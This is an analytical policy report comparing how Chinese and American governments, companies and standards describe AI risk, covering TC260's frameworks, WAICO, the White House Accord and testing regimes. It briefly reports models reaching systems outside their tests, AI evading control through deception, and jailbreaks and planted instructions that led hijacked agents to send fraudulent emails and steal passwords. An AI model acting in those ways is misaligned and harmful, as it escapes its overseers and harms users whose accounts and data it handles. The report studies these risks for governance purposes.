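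Version 2.0 keeps supply chain security among its governance measures, and Geopolitechs lists it together with open-source security. Sheehan and Singer call the open-source material the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-source models. TC260 warned that flaws in such a model can spread to everything developers build on it, and that open-source models could make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The only remedy it offered was to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

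The new grading system rates the risk of AI systems on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on how capable they are, what people use them for and how widely. Regulators in each sector still have to turn these levels into rules. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard. If that standard includes measurable thresholds, it could help negotiators agree on which systems and incidents matter. Version 1.0 also lacked such thresholds. It proposed registering AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but gave no number.

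### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

The World AI Conference in Shanghai published the Plan on 26 July 2025, and Premier Li Qiang announced it there. It has no legal force. In the official English, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the drafters call on "all parties" to act, but give nobody a deadline or a duty. Most of its thirteen points concern the spread of AI rather than its dangers:

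- **Safety.** Point 10 covers risk assessment, testing, emergency response, data security and ways to trace AI services. Shorter passages elsewhere propose regular safety checks on AI in public services and safety guidelines for open-source communities.
- **Development.** Several points promote computing infrastructure, data, clean energy and the use of AI in industry and public services.
- **Capacity building.** Leading AI countries should help developing ones through joint laboratories, training and shared datasets. This point also mentions "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment".
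- **Open source.** Countries should build open-source communities across borders and share technical resources that are not sensitive.
- **The UN.** The United Nations should be the main channel for digital governance, with support for its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Plan's safety point borrows heavily from version 1.0 of the framework. Graded management, secure development standards and a traceability system for AI services appear in both, and the official translations share the awkward phrase "emergency response of AI safety risks and threats". But the Plan omits the framework's most specific dangers. It does not mention weapons, loss of control or human control, and "controllability" appears only as a general aim in the introduction. It also drops the accusation against "certain countries", although point 2 asks for countries to "reduce and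 remove technology barriers". These omissions make the Plan less offensive to American readers than the framework, but also less useful for naming specific dangers.

The English version also depends on the translator. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a separate English rendering of the Chinese news agency's text, differs from the foreign ministry's version in several places:

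| Passage | Foreign ministry's English | Separate rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Point 8, areas for standards | "security, industry and ethics" | "safety, industry, and ethics" |
| Point 10, heading | "governance of AI safety" | "artificial intelligence security governance" |
| Point 10, what to share | information | "threat information" |
| Point 12, mutual recognition | "safety assessment" | "security assessment" |

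"Safety" and "security" swap places between points 8 and 10, as one would expect, since both translate *anquan*. The choice matters most in point 12. An American developer might agree to recognise Chinese safety tests, but "security assessment" could remind it of the Chinese inspectors who wanted source code from bank suppliers in 2015. The separate translation is narrower on sharing, because "threat information" suggests warnings about attacks more than reports of accidents.

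The translations also differ on the Plan's most political claim. In the foreign ministry's English, AI is "an international public good", but in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) it "can also be" one, which is only a hope about what AI could become. The separate rendering in the table agrees with the foreign ministry, so the translations alone do not settle which wording is closer to the Chinese. The foreign ministry's stronger wording would commit an American signatory to more, because a country that controls exports of a public good appears to be withholding something that belongs to everyone.

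### Influence or fairness

The Plan came out a few days after the White House released its own AI action plan. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) interprets the Chinese document as a sign of Beijing's ambition to shape global governance while technological competition intensifies. This reading is reasonable because countries that adopt Chinese infrastructure, models and technical standards may keep buying Chinese technology and support Beijing when international bodies write rules. At the launch, Li warned delegates about an AI "monopoly", and Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* sees the accompanying proposal for a new organisation as a challenge to US influence.

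Readers in countries without advanced chips may see the same clauses differently. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a few countries and companies that hold most of the computing power, data and models. Developing countries face high costs, weak support for local languages and little say over rules. Without effective cooperation, they could remain suppliers of data and buyers of finished products. For these countries, training and open models are a practical need, and a plan with only safety rules would look like a way to keep latecomers behind. *Toward a Shared Future*, an article from the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, presents the Plan as a call for inclusive governance.

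The two readings can both be right, as they are in Malaysia. Yao describes a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open-source models, as part of a national effort to build sovereign AI. Malaysia gains capacity it wants, and China gains a customer and an example for other countries. An American official would notice China's gains first, so safety wording that comes with Chinese chips and models will struggle to gain acceptance in Washington even when nobody objects to the wording itself.

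Supporters of the fairness reading can also use the language of an AI race. The commentary *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* divides global governance into a Chinese-led path of openness and a US-led path of export controls, which leaves little room to discuss a danger that both countries face.

### What has happened since

The Plan's most visible result is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed at the 2025 conference. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more joined soon afterwards, and describes the members as mostly Asian, African and Latin American, with some from Europe. The United States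 is not a member. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan reported that representatives of countries including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania also signed on 31 July.

Under its founding agreement, WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). When it was founded, its members had not yet settled its leadership and governance, and it was unclear how much of its work would concern safety. Geopolitechs had expected WAICO to replace the China AI Safety and Development Association, the Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, as China's main vehicle for safety governance. That would be awkward for American researchers, because their natural Chinese partner would be a body their government has not joined.

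The organisation's relation to the UN is also open to both readings. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an effort to shape governance outside the UN system. The 2024 framework had supported an international AI institution "within the United Nations framework", whereas WAICO is independent. But *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

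Other follow-up has mostly concerned development. China proposed international initiatives on applying AI across the economy and on open source. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, mainly for developing countries. On 17 July 2026, Chinese government departments issued another cooperation plan covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open source, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The conference also produced an action plan on the ethical governance of AI. The two UN bodies the Plan supported have started work. The scientific panel has 40 experts, and the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026.

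### What an American official could use

An American official who wants to raise a danger in terms Beijing already uses will find more of them in the frameworks than in the Plan. The sorting below is a judgement about wording, and a US agency could still reject an acceptable phrase because of its source.

| Entry | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False output, poisoned data, adversarial attacks | Unchanged | These are engineering faults, and the entries blame no country |
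| AI that helps non-experts make weapons of mass destruction | Unchanged | The entry names the user and the harmful act |
| Ability to switch to human methods after an accident | Unchanged | An operator can test it in a drill |
| AI becoming uncontrollable | Reword | Self-replication is testable, but self-awareness is not |
| Sharing information on risks and threats | Reword | Governments would have to list the incidents they mean |
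| Mutual recognition of safety assessments | Reword | Each side would need to know which tests it was accepting |
| Supply chain security | Reword in part | Checks for flaws and tampering can stay, but the accusation cannot |
| "Ideological security" and "cognitive warfare" | Leave out | They tie AI safety to the protection of a political order |
| Removal of "technology barriers" | Leave out | It would concede China's complaint about export controls |

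Labelling AI-generated content can be separated from "cognitive warfare", because people can label an image as machine-made without deciding which political opinions are dangerous. Hong considers China's approach to labelling and tracing such content consistent with American and European practice.

MacCarthy and Schonander advised against pressing China over open models, but the open-source entry in version 2.0 contains the same concern in Chinese experts' own words. An American delegate could ask how TC260 proposes to stop criminals from training "malicious models", and the Chinese side would be discussing its own document.

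## American official words for AI risk

American officials have changed their words for AI risk faster than Chinese leaders have. Under President Biden, officials used "safety" for almost any harm from AI. During 2025, the Trump administration spoke mainly of security and winning a race. In 2026, officials put "safety" back into their texts but kept the race language.

### "Safe, secure and trustworthy" under Biden

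On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, an instruction to federal agencies on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers and competition, and risks to national security. With so many dangers listed, the three adjectives could not refer to any one of them.

The order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. A provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training determined which models were covered. The order gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

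Biden's diplomats took the phrase to the United Nations. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The resolution is not binding and does not cover military AI, but China was one of its more than 120 co-sponsors, which shows that Beijing could accept an American phrase when it came through the UN.

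The UN resolution's Chinese title, which uses the phrase 安全、可靠和值得信赖, translates "safe" as 安全 (*anquan*) and "secure" as 可靠 ("reliable"). The translators of Xi's July 2026 speech may have followed the same pairing. If so, they wrote "secure" instead of "reliable" out of habit, not to stress security.

### From safety to security

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. In June the Commerce Department changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

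CAISI's name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but its mission shifted to focus on national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The mission no longer included bias and disinformation. A Chinese reader could easily miss this change, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

The race language was much more prominent. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with a statement by Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance is a national security imperative. The same text, archived as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

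The plan still covered safety, recommending research into how frontier systems work and how people can control them, as well as government tests of frontier models for national security risks. But it also recommended countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI. The plan's title would probably put off Chinese diplomats, even though Chinese engineers would agree with much of what it says about research.

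In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control and govern AI centrally. This was a sharp but incomplete break from the resolution of 18 months earlier. Geopolitechs notes that even under Biden, American officials were wary of words such as "rules" and "standards" and preferred to speak of building a global "consensus".

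### How "safety" came back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. A month later, in an interview that Geopolitechs reproduces, Bessent said that the United States and China would discuss "best practices" to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He wanted as much innovation as possible with "the highest level of safety". He also called the United States the undisputed leader and said China was substantially behind.

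The title of the order that Trump signed in June included "innovation" and "security" but not "safety". That month the administration also applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models" but declined to publish it, so Chinese officials could not use it to learn what Washington meant by "frontier".

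Trump's own statements from September onwards do not follow a steady course:

- **13 September.** Trump accepts that AI needs some regulation, but says that winning the competition would help to deal with the risks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).
- **14 September.** He calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and writes that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes the posts.
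- **22 September.** At the UN he rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.
- **24 September.** Before meeting Xi, he posts "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports both this and the UN remark.
- **29 September.** He signs a safety accord with six AI companies and calls it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.
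- **8 November.** He tells CBS that the risks are manageable and that he does not object to guardrails, provided they do not leave the country far behind China.
- **19 November.** He warns against robust regulation that would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).
- **4 December.** He says that the technology "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful", in remarks quoted by Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

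The position that the United States must stay ahead of China changes least across these statements. The meaning of "guardrail" varies more, referring to a rule in some, a president in one and a government department in another.

The written commitments are more consistent. The signers of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the name refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

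1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

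Strikingly, the text that Trump signed two weeks after the "hoax" posts uses the word "alignment". The companies also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), which describes a form of loss of control without using the term. This promise addressed a problem that had already occurred, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models reaching systems outside their tests.

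Public opinion may also have helped bring "safety" back. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

The Accord creates no legal duties. In December the White House published deadlines for it, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form a team to monitor "model safety" and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor well before anyone can say whether its models are safe.

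### How the words sound in Beijing

Chinese specialists object most to the race language. In the first essay of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection by Chinese researchers, Xiao argues that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions. Xiao warns that if officials treat every advance by one country as a loss for the other, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult just when both need it. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, kept the word "race" but tried to change its meaning. He described "a race of catching up with one another", without a winner and a loser, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

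Chinese commentators have made a more serious charge, that Washington uses AI safety as cover for a technological blockade. The charge returned in September 2026 after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide and continued limits on chip sales to China. He wrote that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, objected in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) that such arguments could make safety a zero-sum issue. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

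Both were answering Amodei, a company executive whose advice Trump rejected within days, so the episode is poor evidence about the American government's motives. It better illustrates how a safety message fails. Amodei had argued for both safety and holding China back in one essay, so readers in Beijing did not have to guess at a link between them. Kimmel adds that some American policymakers regard China itself as the top AI safety risk.

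Washington's actions support the charge only in part. In November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. This restricted China, but American officials have long defended chip controls as a matter of national security and competition, and do not need AI safety as a pretext. The June controls on Anthropic's models also hurt an American company. Pakistan's foreign minister voiced a similar suspicion at the Security Council in September, saying that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

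Trump suspects that American warnings about AI help China. In his "hoax" posts, he wrote that China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. In the same two-day period, Chinese state media treated an American safety warning as a plan to slow China.

Beijing does not object to warnings about AI as such. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI the same weekend as Amodei's essay. One of these risks was a threat to the security of China's political regime, which no American official would want to help protect.

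"Guardrails" has been received most warmly. Xie said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes". When Trump told CBS in November that he did not mind guardrails, Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026) translated the word as 安全护栏, "safety guardrails" or "security guardrails". Adding *anquan* (安全) made the remark sound closer to Chinese policy than it did in English. In the same article, Xiao doubted that the federal government would follow the remark with concrete measures.

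### Terms with support in both American parties

The best guide to bipartisan support is the wording that both the Biden and Trump administrations have put in writing. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons appear in Biden's order, CAISI's mission and the Accord. Both administrations have wanted the most capable models tested, although Biden required companies to report the results and Trump relies on companies' promises. "Frontier" is now a common word for such models in both parties. It appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which Biden's government signed, and in the Trump administration's August framework.

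Support for AI "guardrails" is broad but weak. Trump said in November that he was willing to work with Democrats on guardrails, but he didn't specify any. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a draft of a Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft does not commit either party, but it suggests that support for federal AI rules is no longer limited to one party.

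"Safe, secure and trustworthy" is no longer the standard American official phrase for AI, mainly because it is associated with Biden. The words were not partisan, since Trump had signed an order on "trustworthy" AI in government in December 2020.

### The American terms on the four tests

| Term | Usable by both governments | Same danger in both languages | Free of implied advantage | Checkable |
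|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | Beijing yes, Trump's officials unlikely | No, it covers too much | Yes | Only with added standards |
| "Guardrails" | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Probably | Yes, if the misuse is named | Doubtful | Partly |
| AI that enters systems "in unintended ways" | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, case by case |
| "Winning the race" | No | It names no danger | No | No |

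Bessent's phrase about keeping non-state actors from getting AI models needs a small but important change, because Chinese officials could hear it as pressure on their companies' open-source releases. "Preventing terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons" describes the harmful act rather than access to the models, and leaves each government to decide how to prevent it.

The Accord's wording on unintended access is the most promising in the table because it describes an event that investigators can look for. Its weakness is the word "unintended", which requires them to judge intent, as the 2015 promise on cyber theft did. A government that had ordered a break-in could now claim that an AI agent did it without orders. Records of the agent's instructions could help settle such a case, but the victim country would have to trust records, and perhaps an auditor, supplied by the other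 side.

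## How far the documents overlap, and what the words require in practice

Reading one phrase at a time cannot show how much Chinese and American documents agree overall, so some researchers have sorted passages from both countries into the same categories and looked for matches. This covers far more text, but the categories are broad, and two passages in the same category can require quite different things of a company. The tests that officials and companies run on AI models give a better idea of what the words require in practice.

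### A comparison of 44 documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, AI companies and a few other bodies. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them in the original. The team collected the documents in April 2024 and finished the analysis that June. They left out international declarations to focus on how each country states its priorities at home and to keep diplomatic wording from inflating the apparent agreement.

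The researchers adapted their coding scheme from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University that labels documents by the risks they raise and the governance methods they propose. They labelled individual passages instead of whole documents, and a passage could carry both kinds of label. They also added a category for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, and one for using AI to improve safety. They ended up with 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of the researchers then graded the overlap separately and discussed each disagreement until they agreed.

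"Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding of a risk or method. "Moderate" meant some common understanding with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users who lack information about a system; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
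| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Reliability is an example of strong overlap. The US standards agency NIST defines it as performing "as required, without failure", and China's industry ministry and one of its think tanks use the word in much the same way. The official English version of Xi's July 2026 speech leaves the word out.

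The documents overlap more on problems than on remedies. For instance, documents from both countries express concern that users know too little about AI systems, but they overlap only weakly on who must disclose what.

The "moderate" grade covers some large differences, and the largest concern dangerous capabilities. On chemical and biological weapons, Biden's executive order focused on how much more an AI system helps a would-be attacker than the internet already does. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank under the industry ministry, also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it put them under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography. An American evaluator and CAICT could ask a model the same question and disagree about whether it passed, because the American would look at what someone could do with the answer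 and CAICT at whether the model should have given it.

"Registration" also covers two different kinds of rule, an American one aimed at powerful models and a Chinese one aimed at influential services. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than a set amount of computing, with a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences. China requires companies to file algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

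### What a coded overlap proves

A strong grade is good evidence that negotiators could start discussing a topic without first arguing over what the word means. It is poor evidence of how high a priority the topic is, because the grade depends on whether the passages agree, not on how many there are or how much their writers cared. For example, Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades oversight, but far more discussion of it in the United States. A grade also doesn't show that anyone enforces a rule, since the passages came from company white papers as well as binding regulations.

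The grades also depend on judgement. The researchers had an editor check samples of the coding, but they did not calculate how often separate coders agreed, so another team might move some items up or down a grade.

The sample is also lopsided, with 13 Chinese company documents and only three American ones. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump revoked before the study appeared. The researchers argue that much of American policy, such as chip controls and an interest in setting global standards, stays the same between presidents. This is fair, but it doesn't apply to the findings on bias, a subject Trump's officials have since dropped from the mission of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

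Some weak grades may also come from the choice of documents. The study covered AI policy, so it left out China's Personal Information Protection Law, which probably contains much of Beijing's thinking on privacy.

The study's recommendations are more useful than its grades because they specify which topics belong in which meetings. Governments would discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security, and ways to keep terrorists and criminals from getting powerful models. Standards bodies would discuss reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, but only as matters of commercial product safety. An engineer could talk about a model that fails under unusual conditions without anyone having to mention weapons or rivalry.

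### The companies' promises

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge organised by an industry alliance that works under the industry ministry. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared it with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The Seoul signers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic but only one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai). Singer found that the two texts strongly resemble each other and share some identical wording, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one. Both groups promised to have experts attack their models to look for severe dangers (red-teaming), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal safety teams.

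Singer also found that the two sets of commitments differ on thresholds, and this difference matters more than the resemblance. Thresholds are central to the Seoul commitments, under which a company says in advance which risks would be intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches them, which may include not releasing it. The Chinese signers promised only to "define realistic safety risk baselines", in the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), and did not say what would happen if a model fell short. But they promised more than the Seoul signers about protecting data and infrastructure, and they agreed to take safety measures when releasing open-source models.

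Singer's explanation is that Beijing wants AI to help the economy and does not want to look heavy-handed after its crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, though the signers may simply have preferred a promise nobody could hold them to.

Singer expected the pledge to bring more Chinese companies into the international commitments. China had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, and Singer thinks China tends to launch a domestic version of an idea first so that the idea has Chinese origins. The prediction partly came true. MLex (2025) reported that the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025.

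In July 2025 CAICT and other Chinese institutes published a revised version of the pledge, which the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss (2025) carries in Chinese and English. The revision adds a commitment on international cooperation and a promise to guard against misuse in "high-risk scenarios". But it says less about AI that people cannot control. The 2024 signers had also promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, and this phrase is missing from the new version in both languages.

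It's harder to tell whether the companies have kept their commitments. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was absent from the second round and that none of the Chinese companies in the Seoul group had fulfilled its commitments. A reader replied under the article that the second round was only a plan for future work, so companies had nothing to sign yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just reported on how they carried out the first pledge. The text on Secrss partly supports the reader, since it lists research institutes as the publishers and mentions working with the companies later. Neither DeepSeek's absence nor a company's own account of its compliance is strong evidence of whether the company acted in good faith.

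### The standard for generative AI

*Anquan* has a much more definite meaning in the requirements Chinese companies must meet to satisfy their regulator. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets basic safety requirements for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the filing process that companies must complete with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they can legally offer a model.

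The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, with political content first. A company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk, and update it at least once a month.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright | 5 | 100 |
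| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a company can choose how to distribute the other 870. The first group includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and threats to national unity, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. A model passes if at least 90% of its sampled answers are free of all 31 risks.

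The company also needs 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A developer therefore cannot pass by making the model refuse every question about politics, because the model has to answer some of them acceptably.

None of the 31 risks is about AI that helps people make biological weapons, carries out cyberattacks or escapes human control. Under the 90% rule, a model could pass while giving detailed help with any of these, unless an examiner counted the answer under a general heading such as terrorism or content the law prohibits. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TC260, the committee behind the standard, mentioned using AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 version of its safety requirements but removed this from a later draft. TC260's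 second AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, does cover these dangers, but companies do not have to pass a test on it.

The standard also has ordinary security rules that an American security engineer would recognise. Companies must check models for back doors, watch for attempts to manipulate them through their input, and keep the systems used for training separate from those that serve customers.

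Its English title is disputed. The Chinese authors translated *anquan* as "security", but the American translators mostly chose "safety" because the standard deals mainly with accidents rather than deliberate abuse. Neither word quite fits when a model criticises the Party. The standard counts this as an *anquan* failure, although it involves no malfunction or attack.

### Is the convergence imagined?

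The China Media Project uses this standard to argue that the agreement Singer found is "imagined". Part of its case is that ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge also contributed to the standard, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. These companies therefore knew what the regulator meant by red-teaming when they promised to red-team their models. The China Media Project concludes that the pledge's words about "safety and security" probably refer to a Party-led effort that puts political security first.

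It also examined sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped write and that were sold as a supplement to the standard. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity". Academic research and public art can count as terrorism or extremism. The standard itself is less specific, so these examples show how one influential body interprets it, and other examiners may be more lenient.

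The China Media Project then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, for Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead described the government's work to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones. When asked about Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process'" there. The demonstration used a handful of questions and no American model for comparison, so it cannot show how often such answers occur. It does show that developers have trained the idea of safety found in the sample questions into products that people outside China use. The DeepSeek answer came through an outside provider, so a filter on the company's own website cannot explain it.

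The evidence is strong against reading the pledge as proof that Chinese and Western companies fear the same things. It is weaker against Singer, whose claim was about similar promises by companies, and who noted that Beijing tends to present such projects in its own political language. The standard shows what regulators check first, but it cannot show that nobody in China works on catastrophic risk. The same laboratory can test for forbidden opinions to satisfy the regulator and for weapons knowledge because its researchers are worried about it. The China Media Project partly agrees, saying it is right to try to start a dialogue on catastrophic risks.

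### Chinese work on catastrophic risk

Chinese leaders had placed AI among public dangers before the companies signed their pledge. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting held roughly every five years to set national goals, called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the meeting grouped AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. The official translators chose "safety" for *anquan*, where some earlier documents used "security".

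The most concrete work comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, followed by tests of Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues call this a significant step, because Chinese researchers had previously done little on strategic deception by AI or its use in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The risks and methods were close to those in American and British evaluations, and the laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

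The founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes, proposes thresholds that would give early warning when an AI system could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. The companies' pledge has no such thresholds. But Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. They also judged that China's safety work was far less mature than that of the United States, and that Beijing gave it lower priority than economic growth.

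American policy has made this work harder to access. In March 2025 the US government put one of the association's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist. American researchers may still talk to the academy, but it is unclear how much they may discuss on a technical subject like AI, and Elmgren and colleagues expect some to avoid contact.

### The same questions for the United States

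American officials also test AI for political content, and they too treat the results as a security matter. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common trick to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

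Chinese engineers could check these results and would have reason to care about them, since Chinese users face the same attacks. But CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST's summary lists censorship next to security flaws as a possible risk to national security. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the whole evaluation, including the findings on hijacked agents, as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" that proved American dominance.

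The rates behind the phrase "four times as many" are fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers agreed with misleading Party talking points.

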